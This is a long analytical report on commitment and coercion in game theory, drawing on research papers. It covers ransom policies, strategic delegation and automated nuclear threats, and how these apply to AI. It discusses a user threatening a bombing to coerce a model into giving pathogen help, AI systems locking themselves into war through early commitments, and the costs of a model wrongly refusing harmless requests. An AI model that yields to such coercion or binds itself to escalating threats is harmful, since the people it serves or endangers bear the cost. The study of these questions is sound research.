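Researchers call such problems security games. A defender spreads limited resources over several targets, an attacker picks one, and the payoffs depend on which target he attacks and whether it is defended. Conitzer cites applications at Los Angeles airport and in the US Coast Guard. He also describes a result from *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) that matters for the debate about secrecy. If a resource able to protect a group of targets can also protect any smaller part of that group, then every optimal strategy for a defender whom the attacker has watched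 is also an equilibrium strategy for a defender whom he hasn't. A defender who doesn't know whether attackers have studied its patrols can therefore randomize them with the same odds either way.

An AI model's hard constraints work differently, because the model is meant to follow them every time. A user who finds a way around a rule can try it again. A developer could add something like a random patrol by announcing that it inspects a certain share of conversations without revealing which ones.

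### Committing through a delegate

If the firm that gained by producing 15 units merely announces that output, the rival has no reason to believe it. Once the rival has settled on 7.5 units, the firm's most profitable output is only 11.25. The owner can solve this by hiring a manager under a public contract that rewards him for revenue and charges him for only part of the costs, so that he wants to produce more than the owner would. If the owner sets the terms correctly, the manager produces 15, the rival responds with 7.5, and the firm earns 112.5 before paying the manager. Economists call this strategic delegation, which formalizes Schelling's advice to choose an agent who wants different things.

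The rival's owner can do the same. Polo and Tedeschi, in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, review models in which both owners offer contracts of this kind before the managers choose their outputs. With the numbers used here, each manager produces 12 and each firm earns 72, compared with 100 if neither owner delegated. Each owner gains by committing, whatever the other does, but both earn less when both commit than when neither does. This doesn't contradict von Stengel and Zamir's theorem, which covers games with only one leader.

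More flexible contracts can produce much better results. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) showed that if the contracts are common knowledge, delegation can make any Pareto-optimal outcome of the original game the only equilibrium in which every threat is credible. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player could do better without another doing worse. The two firms would do best jointly by producing 7.5 units each and earning 112.5 each. An owner without a manager can't commit to that, because she would want to produce more if her rival held back. But she could pay a manager to produce 7.5 units as long as the rival does, and more if the rival produces more. If both owners do this publicly, neither can gain by making her manager more aggressive.

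Polo and Tedeschi extended the result by proving that public contracts can support any outcome that gives each owner at least what she could secure for herself, including outcomes that are bad for both. Delegation can therefore make cooperation possible, but the theory doesn't predict that it will happen. Earlier models gave definite predictions only because they allowed a narrow range of contracts.

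Most of these effects disappear if the rival cannot see the contract or if the owner can secretly rewrite it. Polo and Tedeschi found that a public contract can still hold when secret rewriting is possible, if secret side payments waste some money and larger payments waste more. The owner can then write the original contract so that any later change would cost her too much.

### An AI that cannot commit to silence

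A delegate who shares his employer's goals can also do harm if he cannot commit. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that wants to help a defender and knows more than either the defender or the attacker.

The main result concerns zero-sum conflicts in which the AI cannot tell who is asking and has to give everyone the same advice. It holds if the attacker is at least as good at computing as the defender and can solve certain systems of equations. If the AI tells defenders enough to work out their best strategy in every game, attackers can work out theirs too. The defender can still guarantee herself the payoff she would get if both sides played their best strategies, but she loses any advantage she had from the attacker's ignorance.

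An AI that chooses what to reveal can sometimes avoid this. In one of their games, four situations are equally likely. Knowing the situation helps only the defender in two of them and only the attacker in the other two. If the AI reveals everything, the defender wins half the time, no better than if it revealed nothing. If it reveals the situation only in the two cases that favour her, she wins three-quarters of the time. The AI doesn't need to bind itself to this policy, because in each situation it already does what helps her most.

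Mattsson and colleagues use non-zero-sum games to show that a competent and well-meaning AI can leave a defender worse off than no AI at all. In the clearest example, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker can't tell which. Each cell gives the defender's payoff first.

| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Launch a major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
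| Launch a minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Stay away | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor attack and 1 from staying away. So he makes a minor attack, and the defender, strong or weak, gets 2.

Now suppose an AI knows the defender's strength and can prove it publicly. When the defender is strong, the AI will say so, because the attacker then stays away and the defender gets 3. But the attacker knows this, so if the AI is silent, he concludes that the defender is weak. He then launches a major attack, and the defender gets −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, although the AI did what was best for the defender in both cases.

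If the AI could bind itself never to reveal the defender's strength, the attacker would learn nothing from its silence and the defender would get 2 again. If the attacker still treated silence as a sign of weakness, a strong defender would get 0 instead of 3, and the average would fall from −3.5 to −5, a direct effect of −1.5. But the attacker would no longer have reason to treat silence that way, and his return to minor attacks produces a response effect of +7. A developer might make this commitment by publishing a rule against disclosing security assessments.

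The defender is worse off with the AI whenever a weak defender's payoff from a major attack is below 1, so the disaster need not be as bad as −10. But if the attacker preferred a minor attack even against a defender he knew to be weak, the AI's honesty would do no harm.

Private advice can be harmful too. In another of their games, a defender can guess which of two equally likely situations it is in or decline to guess. A wrong guess brings a large loss, so without an AI the defender declines. The attacker then responds in a way that happens to suit the defender, which gets a payoff of 3. If an AI can privately tell the defender the answer, the defender guesses correctly. The attacker never hears the advice, but he knows the AI is there, so he expects a correct guess and changes his action, and the defender gets only 2. To get 3 again, the defender would have to give up the advice in a way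 the attacker could see.

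## Whether refusing to yield stops coercion or causes a collision

A defender can sometimes gain by giving up good advice, and in an extreme case a person might gain by giving up his sanity. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines that a man breaks into his house and hears him calling the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. The man orders Parfit to open the safe where he keeps his gold, and threatens to start shooting Parfit's children, one by one, if he hasn't done so in five minutes.

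Giving in is dangerous because the family could then describe the man's car to the police, which gives him a reason to kill them all, but if Parfit refuses, the man may shoot one child to show that he is serious. Parfit remembers reading *The Strategy of Conflict* and has a drug at hand that briefly makes people very irrational. He drinks some and is soon reeling about the room. "Go ahead," he tells the man. "I love my children. So please kill them." When the man tortures him, Parfit says that it is agony and asks for more. The man cannot make Parfit open the safe, so he can only flee. He also has less reason to kill Parfit, who now seems unlikely to write down the number of his car.

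Parfit uses the case to argue that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. The man is sensible to drink the drug, even though what he does afterwards is not sensible. In this report's terms, the drug binds him not to yield, but under its influence he may also hurt himself or his children before the police arrive.

### When refusal removes the reason for a threat

Suppose a robber gains 10 if his victim yields and loses 4 if he has to carry out his threat, perhaps because he risks a longer prison sentence. If he thinks the victim will yield with probability y, his expected payoff from making the threat is 10y − 4(1 − y), or 14y − 4. The threat is worth making only if y is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. If he can see that the victim can't yield, y is 0 and he expects to lose 4.

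The robber has to be able to see this, however. Suppose 40 per cent of householders would yield and he can't tell which. Each threat has an expected payoff of 1.6, so he threatens everyone, and those who refuse suffer for it. If only 25 per cent would yield, the expected payoff would be −0.5 and he would stop, which would protect even the householders who would have given in. A refusal that nobody can see in advance therefore does little to protect the person who refuses, but it makes threats against other people less profitable.

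Refusing also fails if the robber has already bound himself. A gang leader who has sworn to his men that he will shoot a hostage every hour may do so even after learning that the victim can't open the safe, because he may lose their respect if he doesn't. Parfit's drug has to work before the robber binds himself.

A third kind of robber gains from carrying out the threat. If the publicity from killing a hostage makes his payoff 2 instead of −4, the threat has an expected payoff of 10y + 2(1 − y). He does better if the victim yields, but the expected payoff is positive even when y is zero.

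### Evidence from refusals to pay ransom

The United States has publicly refused to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers since March 1973. That month the Palestinian group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded the release of several prisoners, including the man who had assassinated Robert Kennedy. President Nixon told reporters that the government would not give in to blackmail, and a few hours later the terrorists murdered two Americans and a Belgian. Jenkins (2018) recounts in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* that Nixon's answer to a reporter's question became general policy.

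The best evidence that such refusals work comes from *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016). The paper compares the United States and Britain with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms, including France, Germany and Italy. Its statistical model identifies points at which the rate of kidnapping changes and estimates how far the kidnappers' earlier successes explain it. For 2001 to 2013, the paper estimates that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the estimate is 26 to 57 per cent.

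The comparison between countries that refuse to pay and countries that pay is less clear-cut than their policies suggest. From 2001 to 2013, kidnappers obtained concessions in 10.7 per cent of cases involving Americans and 23.8 per cent of cases involving citizens of the ten paying countries. Other governments, employers and families often pay for hostages whose own governments refuse. It is also hard to tell whether ransoms lead to more kidnappings, because a group that takes up kidnapping for money will probably collect more ransoms and take more hostages at the same time, even if it would have kept going without the ransoms.

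Jenkins, who has studied hostage-taking since 1972 and helped negotiate ransoms, found little sign that the American policy deters anyone. Terrorists kidnapped 356 Americans between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 British, 143 French and 108 German citizens, so the two countries with the clearest policies of refusal had the most victims. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covered 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001 and also found no clear link between a country's policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped. These totals don't show that refusal is useless, because Americans may be more numerous in dangerous places, or more hated there. Likewise, al-Qaeda's kidnappers in former French North Africa would have found more French people than Americans.

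Jenkins doubts the policy for much the same reasons that refusal failed against the robber. Some kidnappers don't know about the policy or don't believe it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages in Lebanon released, and the kidnappers took more hostages. Other kidnappers want a ransom from a company or family, which American policy has never prevented, and some want publicity or a hostage to kill.

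Both sets of findings could be right. Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing them deters it. If kidnappers take whichever foreigner they can find, they respond to the average chance of being paid, like the robber who can't tell householders apart. Each ransom then puts all foreigners in more danger, but one country's refusal gives its own citizens little extra protection.

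Refusal also seems to make captivity deadlier. A 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, which Jenkins reviews, found that jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages, 32 per cent of their British hostages and 12 per cent of those from other Western countries. If paying ransoms increased kidnappings of Americans by 87 per cent, the top of the range that Brandt and colleagues estimated, jihadists would take 187 Americans for every 100 they take now. If 12 per cent of those 187 died, there would be about 22 deaths, compared with 47 under refusal. On these figures, refusal leads to more deaths even though it prevents many kidnappings.

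That calculation treats the policy as the cause of the whole difference in death rates, but Jenkins thinks jihadists' hatred of the United States explains much of it. The two policies would lead to the same number of deaths if paying cut the American death rate from 47 to 25 per cent. The calculation also leaves out whatever the terrorists would do with the ransom money. Jenkins mentions that the Tupamaros, an urban guerrilla group in Uruguay, needed about 30 bank robberies to raise a million dollars, while guerrillas in Argentina could raise more from a single kidnapping.

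A refusal may also just move the danger to someone else. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the early 1970s, the guerrillas turned to kidnapping corporate executives, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Italy and Colombia tried to prevent such kidnappings by banning ransom payments, with little apparent effect. Jenkins notes that a ban may only lead people to negotiate in secret, and that few people would want to prosecute a family for saving a relative.

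Catching kidnappers seems to reduce kidnapping most. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms, but ordinary criminals there seldom try kidnapping because they are likely to go to prison. In the robber example, a likely loss of more than 10 from punishment makes the threat unprofitable even if every victim pays.

### Rules about acts and goals about outcomes

An AI model could face similar pressure. Suppose a user asks a model how to make a dangerous pathogen and threatens to set off a bomb in a city if it refuses, and suppose the model's only goal is to minimise deaths. It estimates that helping would cause 5 deaths on average, that the bomb would kill 1,000 people, and that the threat has a 1 per cent chance of being real. The expected number of deaths is then 10 if it refuses and 5 if it helps, so the model helps.

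The user can coerce the model without having a bomb, as long as the model gives his story a 1 per cent chance of being true. If the model gives it a lower chance, he can threaten a bigger explosion. He can also threaten anything else the model tries to protect.

A model that simply has a rule against giving such help can always keep the rule by refusing. The threat gives the model no reason to break the rule, because nothing the user does with his bomb changes whether the model has obeyed the rule.

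Anthropic wrote the hard constraints in Claude's constitution as limits on Claude's own actions, not as goals for it to promote. The rule about bioweapons, for example, doesn't tell Claude to do whatever would prevent an attack. The constitution points out that Claude can therefore keep all the constraints at once, because it can always refuse. This holds even if keeping a constraint now means that someone will predictably retrain Claude to break one later. A model whose goal was to minimise future violations might give in to a threat of such retraining.

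Under such a rule, the model will sometimes fail to prevent a harm it could have prevented. If the bomb is real, 1,000 people may die because the model refused. Anthropic accepts in its document that a hard constraint may even be wrong in a particular situation.

Whether refusing is worth the deaths it may lead to depends on how many people would make such threats if they worked. If one in 100 users who make the threat really has a bomb, helping all 100 leads to 500 deaths and refusing them all leads to 1,000. But if people learn that the threat works, bluffers will copy it. Once there are more than 200 such users for every real bomber, helping leads to more deaths than refusing, and with 1,000 users it leads to 5,000. Refusing may also lead to fewer than 1,000 deaths if the real bomber sees that he has nothing to gain and gives up.

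A rule like this probably won't stop people from trying to coerce the model. The robber in the earlier example lost 4 when a threat failed, but a user who makes up a story about a bomb loses only a few minutes. He has a reason to keep trying as long as there is a small chance the model will make a mistake. The hard constraints also cover only a few extreme acts. In most other decisions, Claude is supposed to weigh harms and benefits, so a threat could still influence it.

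### When both sides try to bind themselves

Parfit's robber has no drug of his own. If he did, both men might end up unable to back down.

In the game of chicken from the first section, suppose both drivers try to pull off their steering wheels at the same moment, each attempt succeeds with probability q, and any driver who can still steer afterwards swerves. As before, a driver who swerves alone gets −1 and the other gets +1, while each gets −10 in a crash.

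If the other driver doesn't try to bind themselves, trying is worth q on average and not trying is worth 0. If the other driver does try, not trying is worth −q and trying is worth −10q², because each driver is as likely to be the only one bound as the only one free, so the +1 and the −1 cancel out and only the crash remains. Trying is therefore better whatever the other driver does, as long as q is below 10 per cent. Both drivers try and average −10q² each, when they would have had 0 if neither had tried. If q is 5 per cent, they crash once in 400 games on average, and each loses an average of 0.025 per game.

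When q is above one in ten, a driver who expects the other to try does better to hold back, but each would rather the other held back. If nothing settles who will, the only symmetric equilibrium is for each to try with probability 1/(10q). They then crash once in 100 games, and each loses 0.1 on average, however reliable the method is. They avoid larger losses because fear of the crash makes them try less often as their attempts become more likely to succeed.

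Mutual commitment is much more wasteful when a collision is no worse than giving in. *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007) models two rational negotiators who know exactly how much there is to share and can each make an irrevocable commitment at a small cost. In the only equilibrium where both use the same strategy, they probably fail to agree.

In a simplified version of the problem, two people have 10 to divide. If neither commits, they get 5 each. If only one commits to taking everything, the other gets nothing, and if both commit, neither gets anything. A negotiator who expects the other to commit therefore loses only the cost of committing by doing the same. If that cost is 0.1, each commits 98 per cent of the time in the symmetric equilibrium, and they fail to agree 96 per cent of the time. Each gets 0.1 on average, compared with 5 if neither could commit. There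 are also two equilibria in which only one of them commits and takes everything, which is why Ellingsen and Miettinen see a very unequal relationship as the only alternative to conflict.

Negotiations can still collapse when commitments are unreliable. If both negotiators try to commit and each attempt succeeds with probability q, they reach an impasse only when both succeed, which happens with probability q². Unreliability also gives each negotiator a reason to try even when the other is sure to, because the other may fail. If trying takes little enough effort, both always try, and 81 per cent of negotiations collapse when q is 90 per cent, compared with 25 per cent when q is 50 per cent.

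People in a laboratory did much better than this. In Chlaß and Miettinen's *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025), pairs divided 12 euros. A proposer suggested a division, and a responder could accept or reject it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, neither could commit beforehand. In another, the responder could first commit to a minimum share, and in a third, both could commit at the same time.

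When only responders could commit, they asked for about half or slightly more. If people cared only about money, responders would have demanded 10 euros, leaving the proposer with the 2 he would get anyway. When both could commit, most commitments were again close to an equal split, so they were compatible. In the later rounds, pairs lost almost no money in either version that allowed commitments, while pairs who couldn't commit still lost a significant amount through rejected offers.

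Chlaß and Miettinen think the players' concern for reciprocity and equal opportunity best explains these results. The task also made agreement easy, because 6 euros each was an obvious fair division. Two governments arguing over an island, or two companies over a patent, may each see a different division as obviously fair.

It also matters whether a commitment can be broken. A driver without a steering wheel cannot swerve, but a union leader who has made a rash public pledge can still accept some embarrassment and settle. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* models the second kind of commitment, in which a negotiator can back down but suffers a loss that depends on what the negotiators demanded. In the model, negotiators who know each other well reach agreement at once.

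### Commitment races

If the first to commit wins, each side has a reason to commit early, before it has learned much about the other. Kokotajlo (2019) calls this a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem*, a post about advanced AI systems that choose actions only by their expected consequences. Kokotajlo describes these systems as both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they are worried enough about their reputations.

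In a race to commit, which agent counts as first may not depend on which acts earlier in time. An agent that learns of another's commitment before making its own has to adapt to it, even if it is the older agent. An agent may therefore gain by committing before it considers what others have done, but that is also when it is most likely to commit to something foolish.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems each decide to resist and severely punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks that demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution is bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet years later, they are locked into war.

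Two well-known definitions of a fair bargain can disagree. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose agents A and B are dividing 100 units of a resource, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, because each then gets two-thirds of the most it could use. If A has bound itself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they demand about 117 units in total. Each sees the other as trying to coerce it, although both are asking only for what they consider fair.

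One objection is that an intelligent AI would foresee this problem and make a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the AI would face pressure to commit early, before it had time to become wise about commitments. Another objection is that ruinous fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could bind itself by changing its own code, that its threats might be more credible, and that some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against. People mostly can't commit so completely. As a toddler, one of Kokotajlo's friends would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, but fortunately she couldn't bind herself to do it.

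Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is serious. The argument assumes that agents can make irreversible commitments and that others can inspect those agents. An AI gains little by committing early if others can't tell from its code what it will do. The danger may therefore grow as it becomes easier to verify what an AI system will do, although most safety researchers otherwise want such verification.

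### Making a collision less costly

Two drivers who both fear a crash might agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves. But a driver who is confident that the other will swerve anyway has no reason to agree, and both may have that confidence or pretend to. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this disagreement by changing the game so that some outcomes are better and none are worse, while both sides' strategic reasons stay the same. The two sides can accept it without agreeing on who would have won.

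Such a change is harder to find than one might expect. Suppose the drivers fit better bumpers, so that each loses 5 instead of 10 in a crash. If each goes straight just often enough to make the other indifferent between going straight and swerving, the new bumpers raise that frequency from one time in ten to one time in five. Each driver's expected loss doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, because a milder crash deters them less from going straight.

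Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, solve this with the help of an outsider. Each driver writes "straight" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and both are bound to follow two rules. If at least one wrote "swerve", each drives as they wrote. If both wrote "straight", both swerve and each pays the outsider 10. With the payoffs used here, that is as bad for them as a crash, so they have exactly the same reasons to write "swerve" as they had to swerve.

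The outsider buys the right to this money in advance. If each driver writes "straight" one time in ten, the outsider has a one-in-a-hundred chance of receiving 20, so the right is worth 0.2. The drivers split the 0.2, so each gets back the 0.1 they expected to lose. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that payments between the players alone can't achieve a safe improvement in a symmetric game of chicken like this one.

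The scheme has demanding conditions. The outsider must not be able to influence the drivers, since he profits if both write "straight". The drivers must not commit to writing "straight" before the sale, even though doing so might let them charge more, and they must not learn anything about each other from the price. They also need some way to enforce the whole agreement. If they can choose among several safe improvements, they may start bargaining over which one to adopt. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments between players made safe improvements much more common but tended to make choosing among them harder.

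An agreement made at the last minute may come too late for agents that have already bound themselves. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies computer programs that can read each other's code and that include a routine for renegotiating if their first choices would conflict. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player does best to accept renegotiation at least down to its worst Pareto-optimal outcome. In chicken, that outcome is being the only driver to swerve, so each player is sure of at least −1 and avoids the −10 from a crash.

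A surrogate goal is a form of safe improvement for an AI agent that others may threaten. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. Suppose Bob would lose 20 from the advertisements and his agent refuses 40 per cent of the time. His expected loss from threats that Alice carries out falls from 8 to 0, although he still leaves the market as often as before.

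Unlike a refusal ever to give in, this leaves Alice no worse off, so she has no reason to race Bob to a commitment. But it works only if she believes that the agent really cares about burned money. She is also indifferent between the two threats, so Bob may want his agent to be slightly less willing to yield to the harmful one.

Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios to test whether language models could behave this way. They tested older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Training a model on examples worked much better, as did splitting the task into three prompts. The first prompt has the model check whether the message contains a threat to burn money, the second has it rewrite the threat as an ordinary one, and the third has it respond to the rewritten version without being told about the change.

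The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations that involved burning money but no threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model, compared with about 9 per cent for the trained models. The experiment tested only how the target of a threat responds, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat, which is what would protect Bob.

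### False alarms

An agent bound to punish bullies may also punish someone who hasn't bullied it. Any defender bound to respond to attacks has the same problem if it might mistake something else for an attack.

Suppose an attack is certain unless the defender deters it, and the defender would lose 3 by yielding, as in the earlier deterrence example. If the defender binds itself to respond, the attacker stays away. But there is some chance, e, that the defender will respond to a false alarm and start a war in which it loses 1,000. Its expected loss from being bound is 1,000e, so binding itself is better than yielding only if e is below 0.3 per cent.

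This limit is generous because it assumes that the attack would otherwise be certain. If the chance of an attack is only 10 per cent, the error rate has to be below 0.03 per cent. The limit also applies to the whole period in which the defender is bound. If a warning system has to interpret 1,000 ambiguous signals in that time, its error rate per signal has to be below roughly three in a million, even if an attack would otherwise be certain.

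A less certain response can help. In the deterrence example, a chance of retaliation just above 3/8 was enough to keep the attacker away. If the defender responds to false alarms with the same probability, the limit on e rises from 0.3 to almost 0.8 per cent. A person who checks each alarm could do better by stopping a larger share of the false responses than of the real ones. If e is 1 per cent without a check and the check catches nine false alarms in ten, the expected loss falls from 10 to 1, and the attacker still stays away as long as he thinks the chance of retaliation is above 3/8. Automating nuclear threats, which the next section discusses, removes this protection to make retaliation look more certain.

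A commitment not to yield usually makes mistakes less harmful. If an AI model mistakes a biology student for a terrorist and refuses to answer, the student can look for the answer elsewhere. Suppose a mistaken refusal does 1 unit of harm and helping a real terrorist does 100,000. Refusing then prevents more harm than it causes if more than one request in 100,000 comes from a terrorist. But if there are a million harmless requests for each dangerous one, refusing them all does 1,000,000 units of harm to prevent 100,000.

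## Whether an opponent can see the constraint and believe it

A defender and its opponent can each misread the other. In the leader game, the leader gets 2 instead of 1 by binding herself to D, but only because the follower sees her commitment and replies with R. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that her advantage can disappear if the follower's view of her move is slightly unreliable.

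### When the follower might be mistaken

Suppose the follower sees the leader's actual move 99 per cent of the time and the other move 1 per cent of the time, and he expects her to play D. If he sees U, he assumes it is an error, because he was already sure of D, and he still plays R. The leader realizes that he will play R whatever he sees, so she switches to U and gets 3. But he can work this out too, so he can't expect D. If there is any chance of error, however small, and neither player randomizes, the only equilibrium is the one they would reach without commitment, where she plays U, he plays L and both get 1.

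The commitment fails because the follower is so sure of it that they ignore the evidence. It also fails if checking costs the follower even a small amount. A follower who is sure of D won't pay even a penny to check, and a leader who knows this plays U. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that this happens in many standard models, including models of firms competing over quantities or prices. An AI developer could be in a similar position. If everyone trusted its published behaviour rules so completely that nobody tested its models, it would lose nothing by quietly dropping a rule that had become burdensome.

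Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. Suppose the leader plays D 99 per cent of the time and U the rest. When the follower sees U, there is an even chance that she really played it, because a real U and a misread D are equally common. He is therefore willing to play R some of the time even when he sees U. If he plays R whenever he sees D and about 49 per cent of the time when he sees U, she gets about 1.99 from either move, and neither player has a reason to change.

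That is almost the full value of a visible commitment. If he misreads one move in ten, a similar equilibrium still gives her about 1.88. In *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, Turocy (2016) analyzed Bagwell's example, which has the same structure as the leader game. He found that such an equilibrium exists as long as the follower sees the leader's move correctly at least three-quarters of the time. But the game also has the equilibrium without commitment and a third in which the leader rarely plays D. A leader whose followers expect no commitment may therefore gain nothing by making one.

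Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that the problem seldom arises in practice, because followers are almost never certain what a leader will do. They may doubt that she is rational or be unsure what she wants. Any such doubt gives a follower a reason to check what the leader has done, which gives her a reason to keep her commitment.

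They also consider a follower who sees the leader's move perfectly with probability p and otherwise not at all, while the leader can't tell which. Suppose that in the leader game this follower plays R when he can't see, because he expects D. A leader who cheats gets 1 if he sees and 3 if he doesn't, an average of 3 − 2p. Keeping her commitment gives her 2, so cheating is worse if p is above one half. A thorough inspection carried out slightly more than half the time can therefore support a firm commitment to D, but a constant, slightly blurred view cannot.

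### A test with envelopes

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested a game with the same structure on students in Berlin, who played for small cash prizes. Each leader wrote a move on a sticker inside an envelope and then drew one of 100 numbered chips. Depending on the number, the experimenters wrote either the true move or the false one on the outside for the follower to read. Each group had 20 leaders, who met a different follower in every round. A third group played without errors or envelopes.

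| Chance of a false signal | Leaders who committed in the first round | Leaders who committed in the fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 14 |
| 1 per cent | 13 | 19 |
| 10 per cent | 7 | 14 |

With a 10 per cent chance of error, most leaders initially chose not to commit, as Bagwell's argument predicts, but many changed their minds as they learned that committing worked. In a separate ten-round session with the same error rate, the number who committed rose from 3 out of 11 to 9. Followers mostly took the signal at face value, ignoring only 16 of the 212 signals of commitment they saw in the games with errors.

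These results support van Damme and Hurkens and suggest that an occasional misunderstanding need not ruin a commitment. However, the errors came from a random draw that neither player controlled. In a real conflict, a party that wants to look committed has a reason to produce misleading evidence, so its opponent may distrust whatever it offers.

### Signals that cost something

An opponent deciding whether to believe a constraint can look for evidence that would be hard to fake. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to provide it. They can tie their hands, which means exposing themselves to a penalty, such as voters' anger, that they will suffer only if they break their word. Or they can sink costs, which means spending money up front, for example to mobilise troops.

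Tying hands works like the house buyer's bet, which made it too expensive for him to go back on his word. A sunk cost, such as money a government has already spent on mobilising troops, doesn't change whether the government should fight over an island, but it may show how much the government values the island. Suppose one government values the island at 50, another values it at 5, and mobilising costs 10. If mobilising would persuade the opponent to give up the island, the first government would gain 40 by doing it and the second would lose 5. An opponent who sees the troops can therefore infer that he is dealing with the first government.

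In practice a single step often does both. Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that a government pays for mobilising whether or not war follows, but that mobilising also improves its chance of winning. His model includes both effects, and in it governments sometimes bluff successfully, which they cannot do in models with only one. So an expensive signal can still mislead, although it is better evidence than a cheap one.

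### Automated nuclear threats

A leader could bind himself almost completely to a threat by having a computer carry it out, because the computer would not back out at the last moment, as a person might if the threat were suicidal. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Dead Hand. Once switched on, it monitored sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, so a person still made the final decision.

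*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether removing that last human makes a threat more convincing. Schwartz and Horowitz asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if it detects a NATO attack.

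The researchers ran the experiment on 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024 and 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024. The table shows how automation changed their answers.

| | First public sample | Second public sample | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (about 39 per cent in both versions) |
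| Support for attacking anyway | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental use if NATO holds back | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

In the first sample, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when it wasn't. The wording may have contributed to this difference, because participants in the automated condition were told that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later studies because a real system might include an override.

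The MPs' answers are harder to explain. They thought a nuclear launch was equally likely in both versions, yet automation made them less willing to attack. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system that nobody could reason with, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to the public.

The public's fear of accidents complicates the case for automation. A threat works by making defiance more dangerous than compliance. In the first sample, automation raised the perceived danger by roughly the same amount whether NATO complied or not, so it gave NATO little extra reason to comply. The respondents may have reasoned differently, perhaps assuming that backing down would end the crisis before an accident could happen. But a government that automates its threat weakens its assurance that those who comply will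 be safe.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also found that the automated threat made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than a vague threat that didn't mention nuclear weapons. The 2026 version found no significant difference on these questions between the automated threat and the explicit threat under Putin's control, so making the threat explicit may have mattered more than automating it.

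The experiment also leaves out the hardest part of making the threat, which is getting an opponent to believe it. Respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government could announce such a system without building it, or build it with a secret override. Even if it showed the machinery to foreign observers, they would still have to judge whether its leader had really given up control.

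### A country about to gain overwhelming power

Convincing an opponent that one will not attack can be harder still. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a future in which the United States is the first country to develop AI that outperforms people at most or all intellectual tasks. Rivals might fear that this would give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. If they expected the United States to use this advantage to destroy their independence, they might start a war to prevent it.

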